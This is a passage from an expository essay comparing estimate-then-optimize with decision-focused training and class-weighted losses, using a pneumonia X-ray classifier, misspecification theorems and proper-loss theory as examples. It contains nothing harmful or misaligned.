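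Hu and colleagues simulated both methods 500 times at each of several sample sizes from 32 to 2,048. Regret fell roughly in proportion to 1/*n* when estimating first and to 1/*n*^(2/3) with integrated training. Ten times as much data would therefore reduce regret by a factor of about ten when estimating first, but by a factor of less than five with integrated training.

They then prove a general version for decisions with linear costs, which include yes-or-no classification. The result depends on how often the two best options are nearly tied, because a small prediction error can then change the decision. They describe this with a number *α*, which is larger when near-ties are rarer. Their guarantee shrinks as *n* to the power −(1 + *α*)/(2 + *α*) for integrated training and −(1 + *α*)/2 for estimating first. At *α* = 0, the worst case, both powers are −1/2 and the methods look equally good.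 At any higher *α*, the guarantee for estimating first improves faster.

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) extends the comparison to nonlinear costs. It assumes that the model family is well-specified, meaning that some setting of the parameters gives the true probabilities. With enough data, both methods then approach zero regret at the same rate, but estimating first does better in that, for any level of regret, it is at least as likely as integrated training to stay below it.

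The proof uses the classical result that maximum likelihood gives the smallest possible parameter errors in large samples when the family is well-specified. For a classifier, maximum likelihood is the same as minimizing log loss. Near the best decision, regret grows roughly with the square of the parameter errors, so any other way of fitting the parameters, including fitting them to the costs, leaves more error and therefore more regret.

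### When integrated training wins

All of this assumes that the model family contains the true probabilities. If it doesn't, the family is misspecified, and Elmachtoub and colleagues prove that the ranking of the two methods reverses. More data no longer guarantees that regret falls to zero. Estimating first converges to the member of the family closest to the true probabilities. Integrated training converges to the member whose decisions have the lowest regret, so its regret in the limit can't be higher than that of estimating first.

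In one of their experiments, a shop has to order stock before it knows the demand, and running short costs five times as much per unit as having stock left over. The shop should therefore order more than the average demand, by an amount that depends on how much demand varies. In the misspecified version, the model has the wrong figure for this variation. For one product, average demand is 3 units with a standard deviation of 1, but the model assumes a standard deviation of 5. Estimating first gets the average right but adds too large a safety margin, ordering about 7.8 units when 4 would be best. Integrated training can compensate by lowering its estimate of the average, which makes the estimate wrong but improves the orders.

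Elmachtoub and colleagues also varied how wrong the assumed model of the variation was. Estimating first did best when the model was nearly correct, and the ranking of the methods gradually reversed as the model got worse. The pattern held with only 10 to 50 observations, although the theorems are about large samples.

The model in the three-patient example is misspecified, because two groups can't represent three probabilities. The disagreement over the argument's first premise depends partly on why a model fails to learn everything. Its family may leave out the truth, or it may have too little data. The theory supports training on the objective when the family leaves out the truth. Scarce data alone is not a reason to do so, and may be a reason to estimate first, since that makes fuller use of each observation. *DFF* (2025), which proposes a way to fine-tune predictors for decisions, warns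 that decision-focused learning tends to give biased predictions when data is limited.

In practice, the two problems are hard to separate. Elmachtoub and colleagues caution that a correct model may need too many parameters to estimate accurately from a small dataset. An engineer might then sensibly choose a simpler, slightly wrong model, and the argument for integrated training would apply again.

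### Experiments with flexible and inflexible models

Elmachtoub and Grigas tested SPO+ on finding the shortest path through a five-by-five grid with 40 roads. They made the true travel times increasingly curved functions of five features while keeping the model linear. When the relationship was linear or nearly so, SPO+ and least squares performed about equally well, with least squares slightly better on noisy data. As the curvature increased, SPO+ did better than least squares. The closest competitor was then a random forest, a flexible method that combines many decision trees, which performed about as well as SPO+ once it had 5,000 training examples.

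Hu and colleagues used a similar grid to compare three model families. Estimating first did better than SPO+ when the family was correctly specified. SPO+ did better with a linear family that left out the curvature, though its regret was still high. The third family was flexible and could closely approximate the truth without containing it exactly. With this family, the regret from estimating first fell towards zero and was only slightly higher than with the correct family, while SPO+ had higher regret. This suggests that an engineer who is free to change an inflexible model may gain more from making it flexible than from using a different loss.

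Hu and colleagues also point out that SPO+ has been proven to lead to the same decisions as the true SPO loss only when the family is well-specified, which is where they expect estimating first to do better anyway. When the family is misspecified, the evidence for SPO+ comes mostly from experiments.

Recent work has mostly confirmed the role of misspecification. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) found that, on data arriving one case at a time, decision-focused learning became competitive when the prediction model was badly specified. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) used a transportation problem to repeat the test in which the true relationship becomes more curved while the model stays linear. Ordinary least squares deteriorated the most. In the same experiments, models were also trained for a cautious decision rule, which guards against prediction errors. A loss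 built around this rule led to decisions at least as good as those from a loss built around the ordinary rule, even though the resulting predictions were less accurate. This fairly directly supports the aligned learning premise, at least for linear models.

Designers can also build attitudes to risk into the training loss. Most decision-focused methods minimize average regret, but *Risk-Averse Decision-Focused Learning* trains a model to minimize the average regret in the worst cases, which might suit a hospital that worries more about occasional disasters than routine inefficiency.

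However, the usual benchmarks may make decision-focused learning look better than it is. *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize* (2026) compares methods on finding shortest paths, packing items under two capacity limits and choosing investments, which it describes as representative of the most common linear problems. It scores each method by its total regret as a share of the best achievable total, so a score of 0.05 on the shortest-path task means routes that take 5 percent longer than necessary. But every method in the comparison has to use a linear predictor. If the true relationship is curved, as in the grid experiments, a linear predictor is misspecified, and the theory already predicts an advantage for integrated training in that case.

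A deep network that reads X-rays is much more flexible than a linear predictor, so the closest comparison is probably Hu and colleagues' flexible family, where estimating first did better. But the comparison is loose. The basic theorem of Elmachtoub and colleagues requires a model with no more parameters than the decision has components, and a network like CheXNet has millions of parameters for a single yes-or-no decision. The theorems also assume that training nearly minimizes the chosen loss. Engineers often stop training a deep network well before that point, so what it has learned also depends on how strong a learning signal each loss provides during training.

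## How the training loss changes what a model learns

Autor and colleagues argue that a training loss affects both how a model reports what it knows and how much it learns. They call these choosing and learning. Their main objection to class weighting is that it improves choosing but weakens the reward for learning.

Radiologists can also differ in both caution and skill. *Roy Models*, a set of lecture slides (Autor, 2026), describes research by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu on 3,199 radiologists who read chest X-rays for US veterans and received their patients more or less at random. The radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. They would have missed fewer if the radiologists had differed only in how cautious they were, so some must have been less skilled than others. Class weights of 99 to 1 make a network more cautious, and the worry is that they also make it less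 skilled.

### The learning identity

A weighted network inflates its printed probabilities, so they don't directly show what it has learned. Autor and colleagues deal with this by grouping patients by their printed probability *P* and working out the share *Q* of each group that has pneumonia. *Q* is the posterior that the printed number carries, even if the number itself is far too high. Their learning identity is

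average of *L*(*P*, *Y*) = average of *L̄*(*P*, *Q*).

The left side is the loss computed patient by patient from the true conditions *Y*. On the right, *L̄*(*P*, *Q*) is the expected loss from printing *P* for a group in which a share *Q* is sick. The two sides are equal because everyone in a group has the same printed number, so the group's average loss depends only on that number and the share who are sick. For example, if a network prints 96.1 percent for the hundred patients with the faint shadow, 20 of whom are sick, then *P* is 0.961 and *Q* is 0.2.

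This description divides training into finding informative posteriors and then reporting the best number for each. Autor and colleagues emphasize that the description is only "as if", since a network needn't work in two steps. But it lets them assume the best possible reporting and ask how much the loss rewards better posteriors. They also assume an unlimited supply of test patients, so memorizing the answers to the training X-rays doesn't count as learning.

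### The loss that remains after the best report

Even with the best report, some expected loss remains unless the posterior is 0 or 1. This remainder is the Bayes risk, the lowest expected loss attainable at a given posterior. Autor and colleagues call it the residual learning loss. For log loss with weights *w*₁ for pneumonia and *w*₀ for no pneumonia, it is

*H*(*q*) = −*w*₁*q* log *p* − *w*₀(1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*),

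where *p* is the inflated report *w*₁*q* / (*w*₁*q* + *w*₀(1 − *q*)). To compare this with ordinary log loss, which has two weights of 1, we can write the 99-to-1 weights as 1.98 and 0.02, so that they also average 1.

Plotted against *q*, the Bayes risk is an arch that falls to zero at both ends, where the patient's condition is certain. The expected loss for any fixed report is a straight line in *q*, and the Bayes risk is the lowest of these lines at each point, so it can only bend downwards. Dividing a group of patients into likelier and less likely cases therefore lowers the average loss, and the size of the reduction is the learning incentive for making that distinction.

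Suppose a network learns to split the shadow patients into 20 with a posterior of 0.6 and 80 with a posterior of 0.1. Ordinary log loss falls by 0.106, from 0.500 to 0.395. The weighted loss falls by only 0.0085, from 0.068 to 0.059, or about a twelfth as much. It falls so little because the split hardly changes the network's outputs, which go from 96.1 percent for all of these patients to 99.3 percent for the 20 and 91.7 percent for the 80.

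Autor and colleagues derive this effect from the slope of the Bayes risk. A small change in *q* also changes the best report, but the report is already at the minimum, so moving it slightly makes no first-order difference. The slope is therefore the loss for a sick patient minus the loss for a healthy one, both at the best report:

*H*′(*q*) = −*w*₁ log *p* + *w*₀ log(1 − *p*).

Raising *w*₁ has two opposing effects on the first term. It multiplies the loss for sick patients, but it also pushes *p* towards 1, where log *p* is close to zero. Over most of the range, the second effect is stronger. If all the weight is on pneumonia, the network can output 100 percent for everyone and reach a loss of zero without learning anything.

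The learning incentive depends on the curvature of the Bayes risk, which is how quickly its slope changes, and not on the slope alone. Better information spreads the posteriors out, but their average must still equal the share of patients who are sick. As Gans points out, adding a straight line to the Bayes risk therefore doesn't change what a model should learn. Under ordinary log loss, the slope is zero at a posterior of 50 percent, where there is still plenty to gain from telling patients apart.

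### Weaker incentives above the threshold, stronger ones below

To find the curvature, let *S* stand for *w*₀(1 − *q*) + *w*₁*q*. As *q* rises, the best report rises at a rate of *w*₀*w*₁/*S*². As the report rises, the slope falls at a rate of *w*₁/*p* + *w*₀/(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *S* / (*q*(1 − *q*)). Multiplying the two rates gives

*H*″(*q*) = −*w*₀*w*₁ / (*q*(1 − *q*)*S*).

For ordinary log loss, the curvature is −1 / (*q*(1 − *q*)). The ratio of the weighted to the unweighted curvature is therefore

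*w*₀*w*₁ / (*w*₀(1 − *q*) + *w*₁*q*).

| Posterior *q* | Curvature ratio with weights of 1.98 and 0.02 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.80 |
| 0.3% | 1.53 |
| 1% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 0.04 |

Weighting weakens the learning incentive for probabilities above the hospital's 1 percent threshold and strengthens it for those below. When the weights average 1, the incentive at the threshold is the same with or without weighting, whatever the threshold is.

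Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting raises the marginal incentive at extreme probabilities, and that weighted training might therefore be best where the initial learning is very easy. But extreme probabilities are normal in their main application. A network that has learned nothing gives every patient a posterior equal to the base rate of 0.3 percent, which is in the region where the weights help. Suppose it then learns to separate the patients into two groups, 90 percent with a posterior of 0.1 percent and 10 percent with a posterior of 2.1 percent. The weighted loss falls by 0.0041 and ordinary log loss by 0.0031, so weighting rewards this first step about a third more. Going from there to certainty about every patient would lower the weighted loss by 0.0098 and ordinary log loss by 0.0173, so weighting rewards the rest of the learning about 43 percent less.

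It also matters whether the weakened incentives were for learning anything useful. The hospital treats everyone above 1 percent, so splitting the shadow patients into groups at 60 and 10 percent doesn't change anyone's treatment. Splitting the same hundred patients into 50 at 39.6 percent and 50 at 0.4 percent would let the hospital send half of them home.

| Split of the shadow patients | Fall in log loss | Fall in weighted loss | Fall in hospital's cost per patient |
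|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 10% | 0.106 | 0.0085 | 0 |
| 39.6% and 0.4% | 0.152 | 0.028 | 0.30 |

Weighting reduces the reward for both splits, but reduces it more for the useless one. The reward for the useful split is 1.4 times that for the useless one under ordinary log loss, and 3.3 times under the weighted loss. If a network only has room for one distinction, this favours weighting. But if learning each distinction takes data or training time equivalent to a loss of, say, 0.05, then either split is worth learning under ordinary log loss and neither is under the weighted loss.

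Class weights also direct learning imprecisely. *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) shows that any proper loss is a mixture of simple misclassification losses, one for each decision threshold, and that the curvature of the Bayes risk at *q* gives the weight on the threshold *q*. A loss built only for the hospital would put all its weight on the 1 percent threshold. Class weights shift the mixture towards low thresholds but leave it spread over the whole range.

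The objection to weighting therefore depends on what limits how much a model learns and how that limit compares with the size of the reward.

### Learning at a cost

Gans turns the objection into a theorem by treating training as a choice about how much to learn. He describes a trained model only by the distribution of posteriors it produces across patients, leaving out the pixels and parameters. The average posterior must equal the base rate. Among the distributions that meet this condition, training selects the one that minimizes

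average of *H*(*Q*) + *C*(*Q*).

*H* is the Bayes risk of the training loss, and *C* is a learning cost that represents anything that makes informative posteriors hard to reach, such as limited data, a small network, early stopping or regularization (usually a penalty on large parameters). If *C* were zero, both losses would lead to perfect information and the hospital could use either. In one version, *C* increases with each bit of information the model learns about the patient's condition, an idea Gans borrows from economic models of people with limited attention.

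He ranks distributions by whether one is a mean-preserving contraction of the other, meaning it has the same average but less spread. For example, posteriors of 12 and 18 percent are a contraction of 5 and 25 percent if the two values in each pair are equally common. Randomly swapping some patients between the 5 and 25 percent groups can produce the 12 and 18 percent groups, but reversing this requires new information.

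The main condition, a diminishing value of information, is that Δ = *H*₁ − *H*₀ is convex, where *H*₀ is the plain Bayes risk and *H*₁ is the weighted one. Embedding the preferences then lowers the reward for information, and lowers it more for more informative posteriors. For class weights, the condition means that the curvature ratio never exceeds 1.

Gans also assumes comparability, which means that if training selects different distributions under the two losses, one must be a contraction of the other.

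### The contraction theorem and its proof

Under these assumptions, the posteriors from preference-embedded training are a mean-preserving contraction of those from plain training, or the same. The proof is short. Let *Q*₀ be the best distribution under the plain loss and *Q*₁ the best under the weighted loss. Each must do at least as well as the other under its own loss:

average *H*₁(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₁) ≤ average *H*₁(*Q*₀) + *C*(*Q*₀)

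average *H*₀(*Q*₀) + *C*(*Q*₀) ≤ average *H*₀(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₁)

Adding these inequalities cancels the learning costs and leaves

average Δ(*Q*₁) ≤ average Δ(*Q*₀).

Since Δ bends upwards, spreading posteriors out raises its average. If *Q*₁ were more spread out than *Q*₀, the average of Δ would be higher under *Q*₁, which contradicts the last inequality. Since the two are comparable, *Q*₁ must be a contraction of *Q*₀ or equal to it.

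The proof doesn't require that informative posteriors cost more than uninformative ones. Gans makes that assumption separately to show that the weighted model also has a lower learning cost.

In Gans's worked example, the Bayes risk is *q* − (1 − *t*)*q*², where *t* runs from 0 for plain training to 1 for full embedding. The learning cost is λ/2 times the square of the posteriors' variance. The best variance is then (1 − *t*)/λ, unless that is more than perfect information would give. If a fifth of patients have pneumonia and λ is 10, plain training can sort patients into a group with no chance of pneumonia and a group with a 70 percent chance. At *t* = 0.5 the second group's chance drops to 45 percent, and at *t* = 1 the model learns nothing and gives every patient a 20 percent chance. The example shows the mechanism clearly, but *t* is not a ratio of error costs. Gans assumes that the risk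 curve flattens as *t* rises and doesn't derive this from anyone's preferences.

### The separation theorem

The second theorem shows how the loss of information leads to a loss of welfare. For any fixed action, expected utility is a straight line in the posterior. A person who picks the best action at each posterior gets the highest of these lines, so their expected utility bends upwards. More spread in the posteriors can therefore raise their average expected utility but never lower it.

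So every decision-maker who chooses actions optimally does at least as well with the plain model as with the weighted one. This holds for a hospital that considers one kind of error 99 times as bad as the other, for a hospital that considers it 20 times as bad, and for a doctor choosing among five treatments. Gans calls this the separation principle, in which the model learns the probabilities first and the decision-maker applies preferences when deciding.

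The weighted model can even do worse on its own weighted loss. Training minimizes the sum of this loss and the learning cost, so the model may learn vaguer posteriors that have a lower learning cost.

### A case with two posteriors

Gans illustrates the damage with two equally common groups of patients. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 4, so the hospital should treat patients whose probability of illness is above 20 percent. A model trained with a plain loss puts that probability at 5 percent for the first group and 25 percent for the second. The hospital sends the first group home, with an expected harm of 0.05 × 4 = 0.20 per patient, and treats the second, with an expected harm of 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. The average across both groups is 0.475.

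Now suppose that weighted training moves the posteriors closer together, to 12 and 18 percent. Both are below the threshold, so the hospital sends everyone home. The average chance of pneumonia is still 15 percent, so the expected cost is 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 per patient, about 26 percent more. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because sending patients home is the better choice at both 12 and 18 percent.

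A milder contraction, to 9 and 21 percent, would leave the treatments unchanged but raise the cost to 0.575, because the network would put some patients in the wrong group. If both original posteriors had been on the same side of the threshold, a contraction would not have raised the hospital's cost.

All of this takes the contraction as given. Whether weights of 4 to 1 would cause it depends on their scale.

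### The scale of the weights

Multiplying both class weights by the same number doesn't change the best report or the hospital's decisions. But it multiplies the Bayes risk, and therefore every learning incentive, by that number, while the learning cost stays the same. The table gives the curvature ratio for the same 99-to-1 preference written three ways.

| Posterior | Weights 99 and 1 | Weights 1.98 and 0.02 | Weights 1 and 1/99 |
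|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 1.80 | 0.91 |
| 1% | 50 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Weights of 99 and 1 strengthen the learning incentive at every posterior short of certainty, while weights of 1 and 1/99 weaken it everywhere. Gans proves that his diminishing-value condition holds for class-weighted log loss only if neither weight exceeds 1, and warns that otherwise it "must be checked rather than taken for granted". Unequal weights that average 1 always fail this condition because one of them must exceed 1. Autor and colleagues use such weights to illustrate the flattening, so the contraction theorem doesn't cover their illustration.

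The condition also fails in the two-posterior case if the weights are 1.6 and 0.4. Moving from 12 and 18 percent to 5 and 25 percent lowers ordinary log loss by 0.039 and this weighted loss by 0.044, so the weighted loss more strongly rewards the distinction the hospital needs. With weights of 1 and 0.25, which express the same preference, the weighted loss falls by only 0.028.

Gans recommends holding the scale fixed, but the theory doesn't determine which scale to fix. Autor and colleagues argue that larger weights can't restore the lost incentive, because engineers would compensate with a lower learning rate, the setting that controls the size of each step in gradient descent. Adam, the optimizer they used for the X-rays, largely does this automatically. It divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient, so doubling the whole loss barely changes the steps. Scale matters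 much more when a fixed penalty on large parameters limits learning, because doubling the loss halves the penalty's relative importance.

In their experiments, Autor and colleagues scaled the weights so that a model that output the base rates for every patient would have the same loss with or without them. If pneumonia and no pneumonia were the only conditions and 0.3 percent of patients were sick, the weights would be about 1.17 for pneumonia and 0.012 for no pneumonia. The weighted loss would then have the weaker incentive at every posterior above about 0.17 percent. Compared with weights that average 1, this scaling comes much closer to meeting Gans's condition and makes the flattening argument more plausible for those experiments.

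At any scale, the ratio is about 45 times as high at a posterior probability of 0.1 percent as at 50 percent, so weighting always shifts the relative reward towards distinguishing among low-risk patients.

### Models that neither loss can rank

Comparability is the hardest assumption to satisfy, because two models can easily learn different things without either learning more. In the three-patient counterexample, one model isolated the highest-risk type and the other isolated the lowest-risk type, so neither set of posteriors is a contraction of the other.

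That counterexample fits the rest of Gans's framework if we give the available groupings, and any blurred versions of them, a learning cost of zero and everything else an infinite cost. Weights of 1 and 1/99 then satisfy the diminishing-value condition. Yet the weighted model served the 99-to-1 hospital better, which the separation theorem would rule out if the models were comparable. Gans says models are automatically comparable when each loss has a unique minimizer, meaning a single best distribution. But each loss in the three-patient case has one, so uniqueness doesn't guarantee comparability.

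His better defence is that a single factor often controls how much a model learns, such as the amount of data, the training time or the size of the network. If reducing that factor only makes the information the model had learned less precise, then all the available models can be ranked from least to most informative. This might describe adding noise to a finished model's outputs. It is less convincing for two networks trained on different losses, which can use the same capacity to learn different features of the X-ray.

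A weaker result holds without comparability. As long as the value of information diminishes, weighted training can't produce a strictly more informative model than plain training. It can produce a different model, in which case the decision determines which of the two is better.

Gans proposes a practical test for contraction. An engineer calibrates both models and, for many cut-offs *k*, plots the average amount by which the probabilities exceed *k*, counting those below *k* as zero. The weighted model's posteriors are a contraction if its curve is never above the plain model's, but not if the curves cross. The curves cross in the three-patient case, where the model that isolates the low-risk type has the higher average at a cut-off of 1 percent and the other model has the higher average at 8 percent.

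With more than two conditions, incomparable models become more common. Gans extends both theorems to this case but says that comparability is then a much stronger assumption. This case includes the X-ray networks of Autor and colleagues, which sorted images among fourteen diseases and "no finding".

### Whether gradient descent behaves like a choice

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, tested whether gradient descent's results look as if it had compared distributions of posteriors and picked one, though it doesn't do this. They trained networks to detect pneumonia with loss weights of 7 to 3, 9 to 1 and 99 to 1, averaged the predictions of many networks, and corrected the predictions so that only the information in them mattered.

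The initial hypothesis was that training selects the best model from a fixed set. If so, the networks trained on each loss should do best on that loss, and a designer could safely train on the human's objective. The results were inconsistent with this hypothesis (*p* = 0.0014). The networks trained on the 7-to-3 loss had the lowest loss on all three measures, although the differences were small. On the 99-to-1 loss, they averaged 0.01365, compared with 0.01370 for the networks trained on it.

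Caplin and colleagues then allowed each model on the menu to have its own pseudo-cost, which needn't match computing time or money. If training balances losses against these costs, reassigning the three sets of networks among the three losses should never lower the total loss. The estimates passed this test, and would have failed it if the networks had come in any other order. But only 53 percent of the resampled datasets passed, so this is fairly weak evidence that training balances losses against costs. It is also no evidence that the costs have the properties Gans's theorems need.

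A network might act as if learning were penalized simply because engineers write rules that use the loss to decide how long to train, when to reduce the learning rate and which settings to keep. If the loss no longer falls noticeably, these rules can end learning early.

Other research examines gradient descent directly. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) found that the effect of importance weights fades as training continues in networks without regularization. Penalizing large parameters restored some of the effect, and so did batch normalization, which rescales the values passed between layers. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) provided a theory of this fading in networks that can perfectly separate their training examples. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) reviews such work and reports that weights can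 change how quickly training converges without changing the model it converges to, and that they affect larger models less than smaller ones.

The choice of loss weights may hardly matter if a large network trains for long enough. In Gans's model, the two losses perform equally well when learning is free, because the predictor learns everything about every patient. A network that fits its training labels perfectly has not learned everything, and it may still be wrong about new patients, but in much the same way under both losses.

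The loss weights matter more, and can help, when training stops early. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four kinds of handwritten digit, with 100 examples each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Under the ordinary loss, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits apart only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to frequency, it improved on all the digits together, by about step 70.

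A default cut-off could explain part of this, since a network may have learned something about a rare digit but still output a common one. Real networks and datasets are too complex to show why weights help early in training, so Zhao and Thrampoulidis also analysed a simplified network and tracked the distinctions it had learned. The time this network needs to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to the distinction's strength in the training labels. With a tenfold imbalance, learning to distinguish the rare classes takes about 3.2 times (the square root of 10) as long as learning to distinguish the common ones. Weights in the same ratio make the times roughly equal, and the network reaches the same final solution with or without them.

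This is a serious objection to the view that weighting impairs learning. Pneumonia is rare, and the best results in the X-ray experiments came within the first ten of 40 passes through the data, when the order of learning still matters. However, the simplified network uses squared error and learns its features freely instead of extracting them from images. A square-root rule would also give weights of only about 18 to 1 for a disease that affects 0.3 percent of patients, so weights of 99 to 1 could be too high.

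Autor and colleagues also consider a purely statistical explanation for the failure of weighted training. Equal weights give the most precise estimate when all observations are equally noisy. Weighting 300 pneumonia X-rays at 99 and 99,700 others at 1 reduces the effective sample from 100,000 to about 5,500 (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares). They argue that if this explained the failure, unweighted networks should perform better even without any correction to their outputs, but in their experiments these networks performed worse.

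That reply is not convincing, because an uncorrected network outputs posteriors while the weighted loss rewards inflated numbers. The network would do worse on that loss however precise its posteriors were. The statistical and incentive explanations both predict an advantage only after correction. The statistical explanation also fits the earlier result that maximum likelihood makes the fullest use of limited data when the model family contains the truth. Noisy estimates and weak incentives both leave a network with less informative posteriors, so comparing the final losses can't show which was responsible.

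## Whether any loss is neutral and one predictor can serve every objective

Gans calls strictly proper losses "preference-free" because predicting the true posterior minimizes the expected loss, however the prediction will be used. Ex post correction assumes that the loss is neutral in this way and that people can adjust one trained model to suit any objective they adopt later. Both assumptions hold for a model that learns everything about its cases, but they need qualifying for real models.

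### Proper losses as mixtures of decisions

Many hospitals could use the same pneumonia model, each with its own decision threshold *c*. We can scale each hospital's penalties for the two kinds of error to add up to 1, so that the penalty is *c* for a false alarm and 1 − *c* for a miss. For the hospital with a 1 percent threshold, the penalties are 0.01 and 0.99.

Suppose the model prints a probability *p* for a sick patient. Every hospital with a threshold above *p* sends the patient home, at a cost of 1 − *c*. If the patient is healthy, every hospital with a threshold below *p* gives unnecessary treatment, at a cost of *c*. If the hospitals with threshold *c* have a weight of ω(*c*), the total costs are

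sick patient: ∫ₚ¹ (1 − *c*) ω(*c*) d*c*

healthy patient: ∫₀ᵖ *c* ω(*c*) d*c*.

This total is a proper loss. For a patient with posterior *q*, a hospital does best if *p* is on the same side of its threshold as *q*. Setting *p* = *q* achieves this for every threshold. Any other *p* is on the wrong side of the thresholds between *p* and *q*, which raises the expected total if those thresholds have any weight.

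In *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, Schervish (1989) proved the converse, that essentially every proper loss for yes-or-no outcomes is a mixture of this kind. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) traces simpler versions of the result back to 1966 and uses it to design new losses.

A constant weight of 2 gives Brier loss, since the integral for a sick patient is then (1 − *p*)². A weight of 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)) gives log loss, since the integral is then −log *p*. Log loss therefore gives much more weight than Brier loss to thresholds near 0 and 100 percent, where one kind of mistake is far worse than the other. Zero-one loss has all its weight at 50 percent.

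Brier loss and log loss both weight all thresholds equally, but on different scales. Brier loss does so if we measure thresholds as probabilities. Flores and colleagues point out that log loss does so if we measure them in log-odds, the logarithm of *c*/(1 − *c*) for a threshold *c*. Under log loss, the thresholds from 0.1 to 1 percent together have the same weight as those from 50 to 91 percent. Under Brier loss, the second range has about 46 times the weight of the first. Neither scale is mathematically more natural than the other, so "equal weight for every decision" doesn't pick out one loss as neutral.

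### When the weights matter

The weights matter only when the model has to trade accuracy in some cases for accuracy in others. In a variation on the earlier example, a model must sort three equally common types of patient, with pneumonia probabilities of 0.2, 3 and 6 percent, into two groups.

| Training loss | Type the model isolates | Cost per patient if a miss is 99 times as bad | Cost per patient if a miss is 19 times as bad |
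|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.2 percent | 0.703 | 0.583 |
| Brier loss | 6 percent | 0.969 | 0.516 |

Brier loss depends on absolute differences, and 3 percent is slightly further from 6 percent than from 0.2 percent. Log loss is more sensitive to ratios, and 3 percent is 15 times 0.2 percent but only half of 6 percent.

The log-loss model is better for a hospital with a 1 percent threshold, which needs to separate the 0.2 percent type from the others, while the Brier model is better for a hospital with a 5 percent threshold, which needs to find the 6 percent type. Both models are perfectly calibrated, and neither training loss contains a cost ratio, but an engineer who chooses between these losses by habit still determines which hospital gets the more useful model.

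### Log loss against Brier loss

Gans nevertheless ranks log loss above Brier loss. Each threshold's weight is the negative of the Bayes risk's curvature there, so his contraction argument applies to any two proper losses, not just to weighted and unweighted ones. The weight is at least 4 everywhere for log loss and 2 for Brier loss, so log loss rewards informative posteriors more at every threshold. Under the assumptions of his separation theorem, including comparability, the log-loss model is at least as good for every decision-maker. The two models in the table aren't comparable in this way, so the Brier model can be better for one of the hospitals.

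The ranking also depends on scale, as Gans acknowledges. Multiplying Brier loss by 3 would raise its threshold weight to 6, which is more than log loss's weight at any threshold between 21 and 79 percent, and neither loss would then rank above the other. The ranking holds only for multipliers up to 2. Some definitions of Brier loss already include a factor of 2 because they add the squared errors for both outcomes.

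### Weighted and tailored losses

Class-weighted log loss is also a mixture of threshold decisions. A model trained with it outputs inflated probabilities, but an engineer can invert them to recover the posterior, and the loss is strictly proper when written in terms of that posterior. *Composite Binary Losses* describes such losses as a proper loss combined with a link function, which converts between the probability and the model's output.

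The next table compares how the three losses weight different thresholds, using the curvature of each loss's Bayes risk. Each column is scaled to equal 1 at a threshold of 50 percent.

| Threshold | Brier loss | Log loss | Log loss weighted 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 250 | 11,400 |
| 1% | 1 | 25 | 638 |
| 10% | 1 | 2.8 | 12.9 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

So an engineer choosing between weighted and unweighted training is choosing between two mixtures, both of which make assumptions about which decisions matter. The table also shows that class weights are imprecise. The weighted loss puts about 18 times as much weight on a threshold of 0.1 percent as on the hospital's threshold of 1 percent.

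A middle option is a proper loss tailored to the thresholds that people are likely to use. Buja and colleagues propose weights of the form

ω(*c*) = *c*^(α − 1) × (1 − *c*)^(β − 1),

which is the shape of a Beta distribution. Setting α and β to 0 gives log loss, and setting both to 1 gives a multiple of Brier loss. Larger values concentrate the weight around α/(α + β). With α = 2 and β = 198, for example, the average threshold is 1 percent and the standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points. Every loss in this family is strictly proper, so the model still aims to report posteriors and the hospital still sets its own threshold. The preferences affect only which posteriors the model learns most accurately.

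Buja and colleagues test this on an artificial problem from Hand and Vinciotti, in which the true probability rises like a spiral staircase around one corner of a square. For any threshold, a straight line separates the cases above it from those below, but the line's angle depends on the threshold. Ordinary logistic regression, a linear model trained on log loss, gives a compromise angle that suits a threshold of about 50 percent. Training with a loss tailored to 30 percent produces a line close to the right one for that threshold.

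Buja and colleagues also tested tailoring on real diabetes data, with 724 cases and 400 random splits into training and test sets. A linear model tailored to a 90 percent threshold had lower costs than logistic regression at a 95 percent threshold. Its advantage was borderline at 90 percent, and it did marginally worse at 50 percent. The gain is modest for a loss designed for this purpose. They expect tailoring to help most with linear models and less with flexible ones, which fits the evidence that training on decisions helps when the model family does not include the true model.

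Tailoring the loss also makes training harder. With the usual S-shaped final step, losses in this family are convex in the model's raw score only if α and β are between −1 and 0, so any loss concentrated around a threshold can have misleading local minima. As the weight narrows to a single threshold, the loss becomes the hospital's cost function, which has no slope for gradient descent to follow.

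People often know a plausible range of thresholds but not an exact one, like the clinicians whose thresholds for ovarian tumours ran from 5 to 40 percent. To evaluate models in such cases, Flores and colleagues provide versions of Brier loss and log loss that average only over a chosen range of thresholds. For the clinicians' range, the calculation raises any prediction below 5 percent to 5 and lowers any above 40 percent to 40, computes the ordinary loss, and subtracts what a perfect forecaster would score under the same limits. Predictions of 0.1 and 4 percent then count the same, because they would lead every clinician in the range to the same decision.

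### Why calibration is not enough

If a model reported the true probability of pneumonia given everything in the X-ray, people could adjust its output for any objective concerning pneumonia. In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) give a short proof of this, but add that learning the true probabilities from data is impossible in general. Calibration is a more realistic goal, but a model that gives every patient the average rate is also calibrated, and using it can lead to bad decisions.

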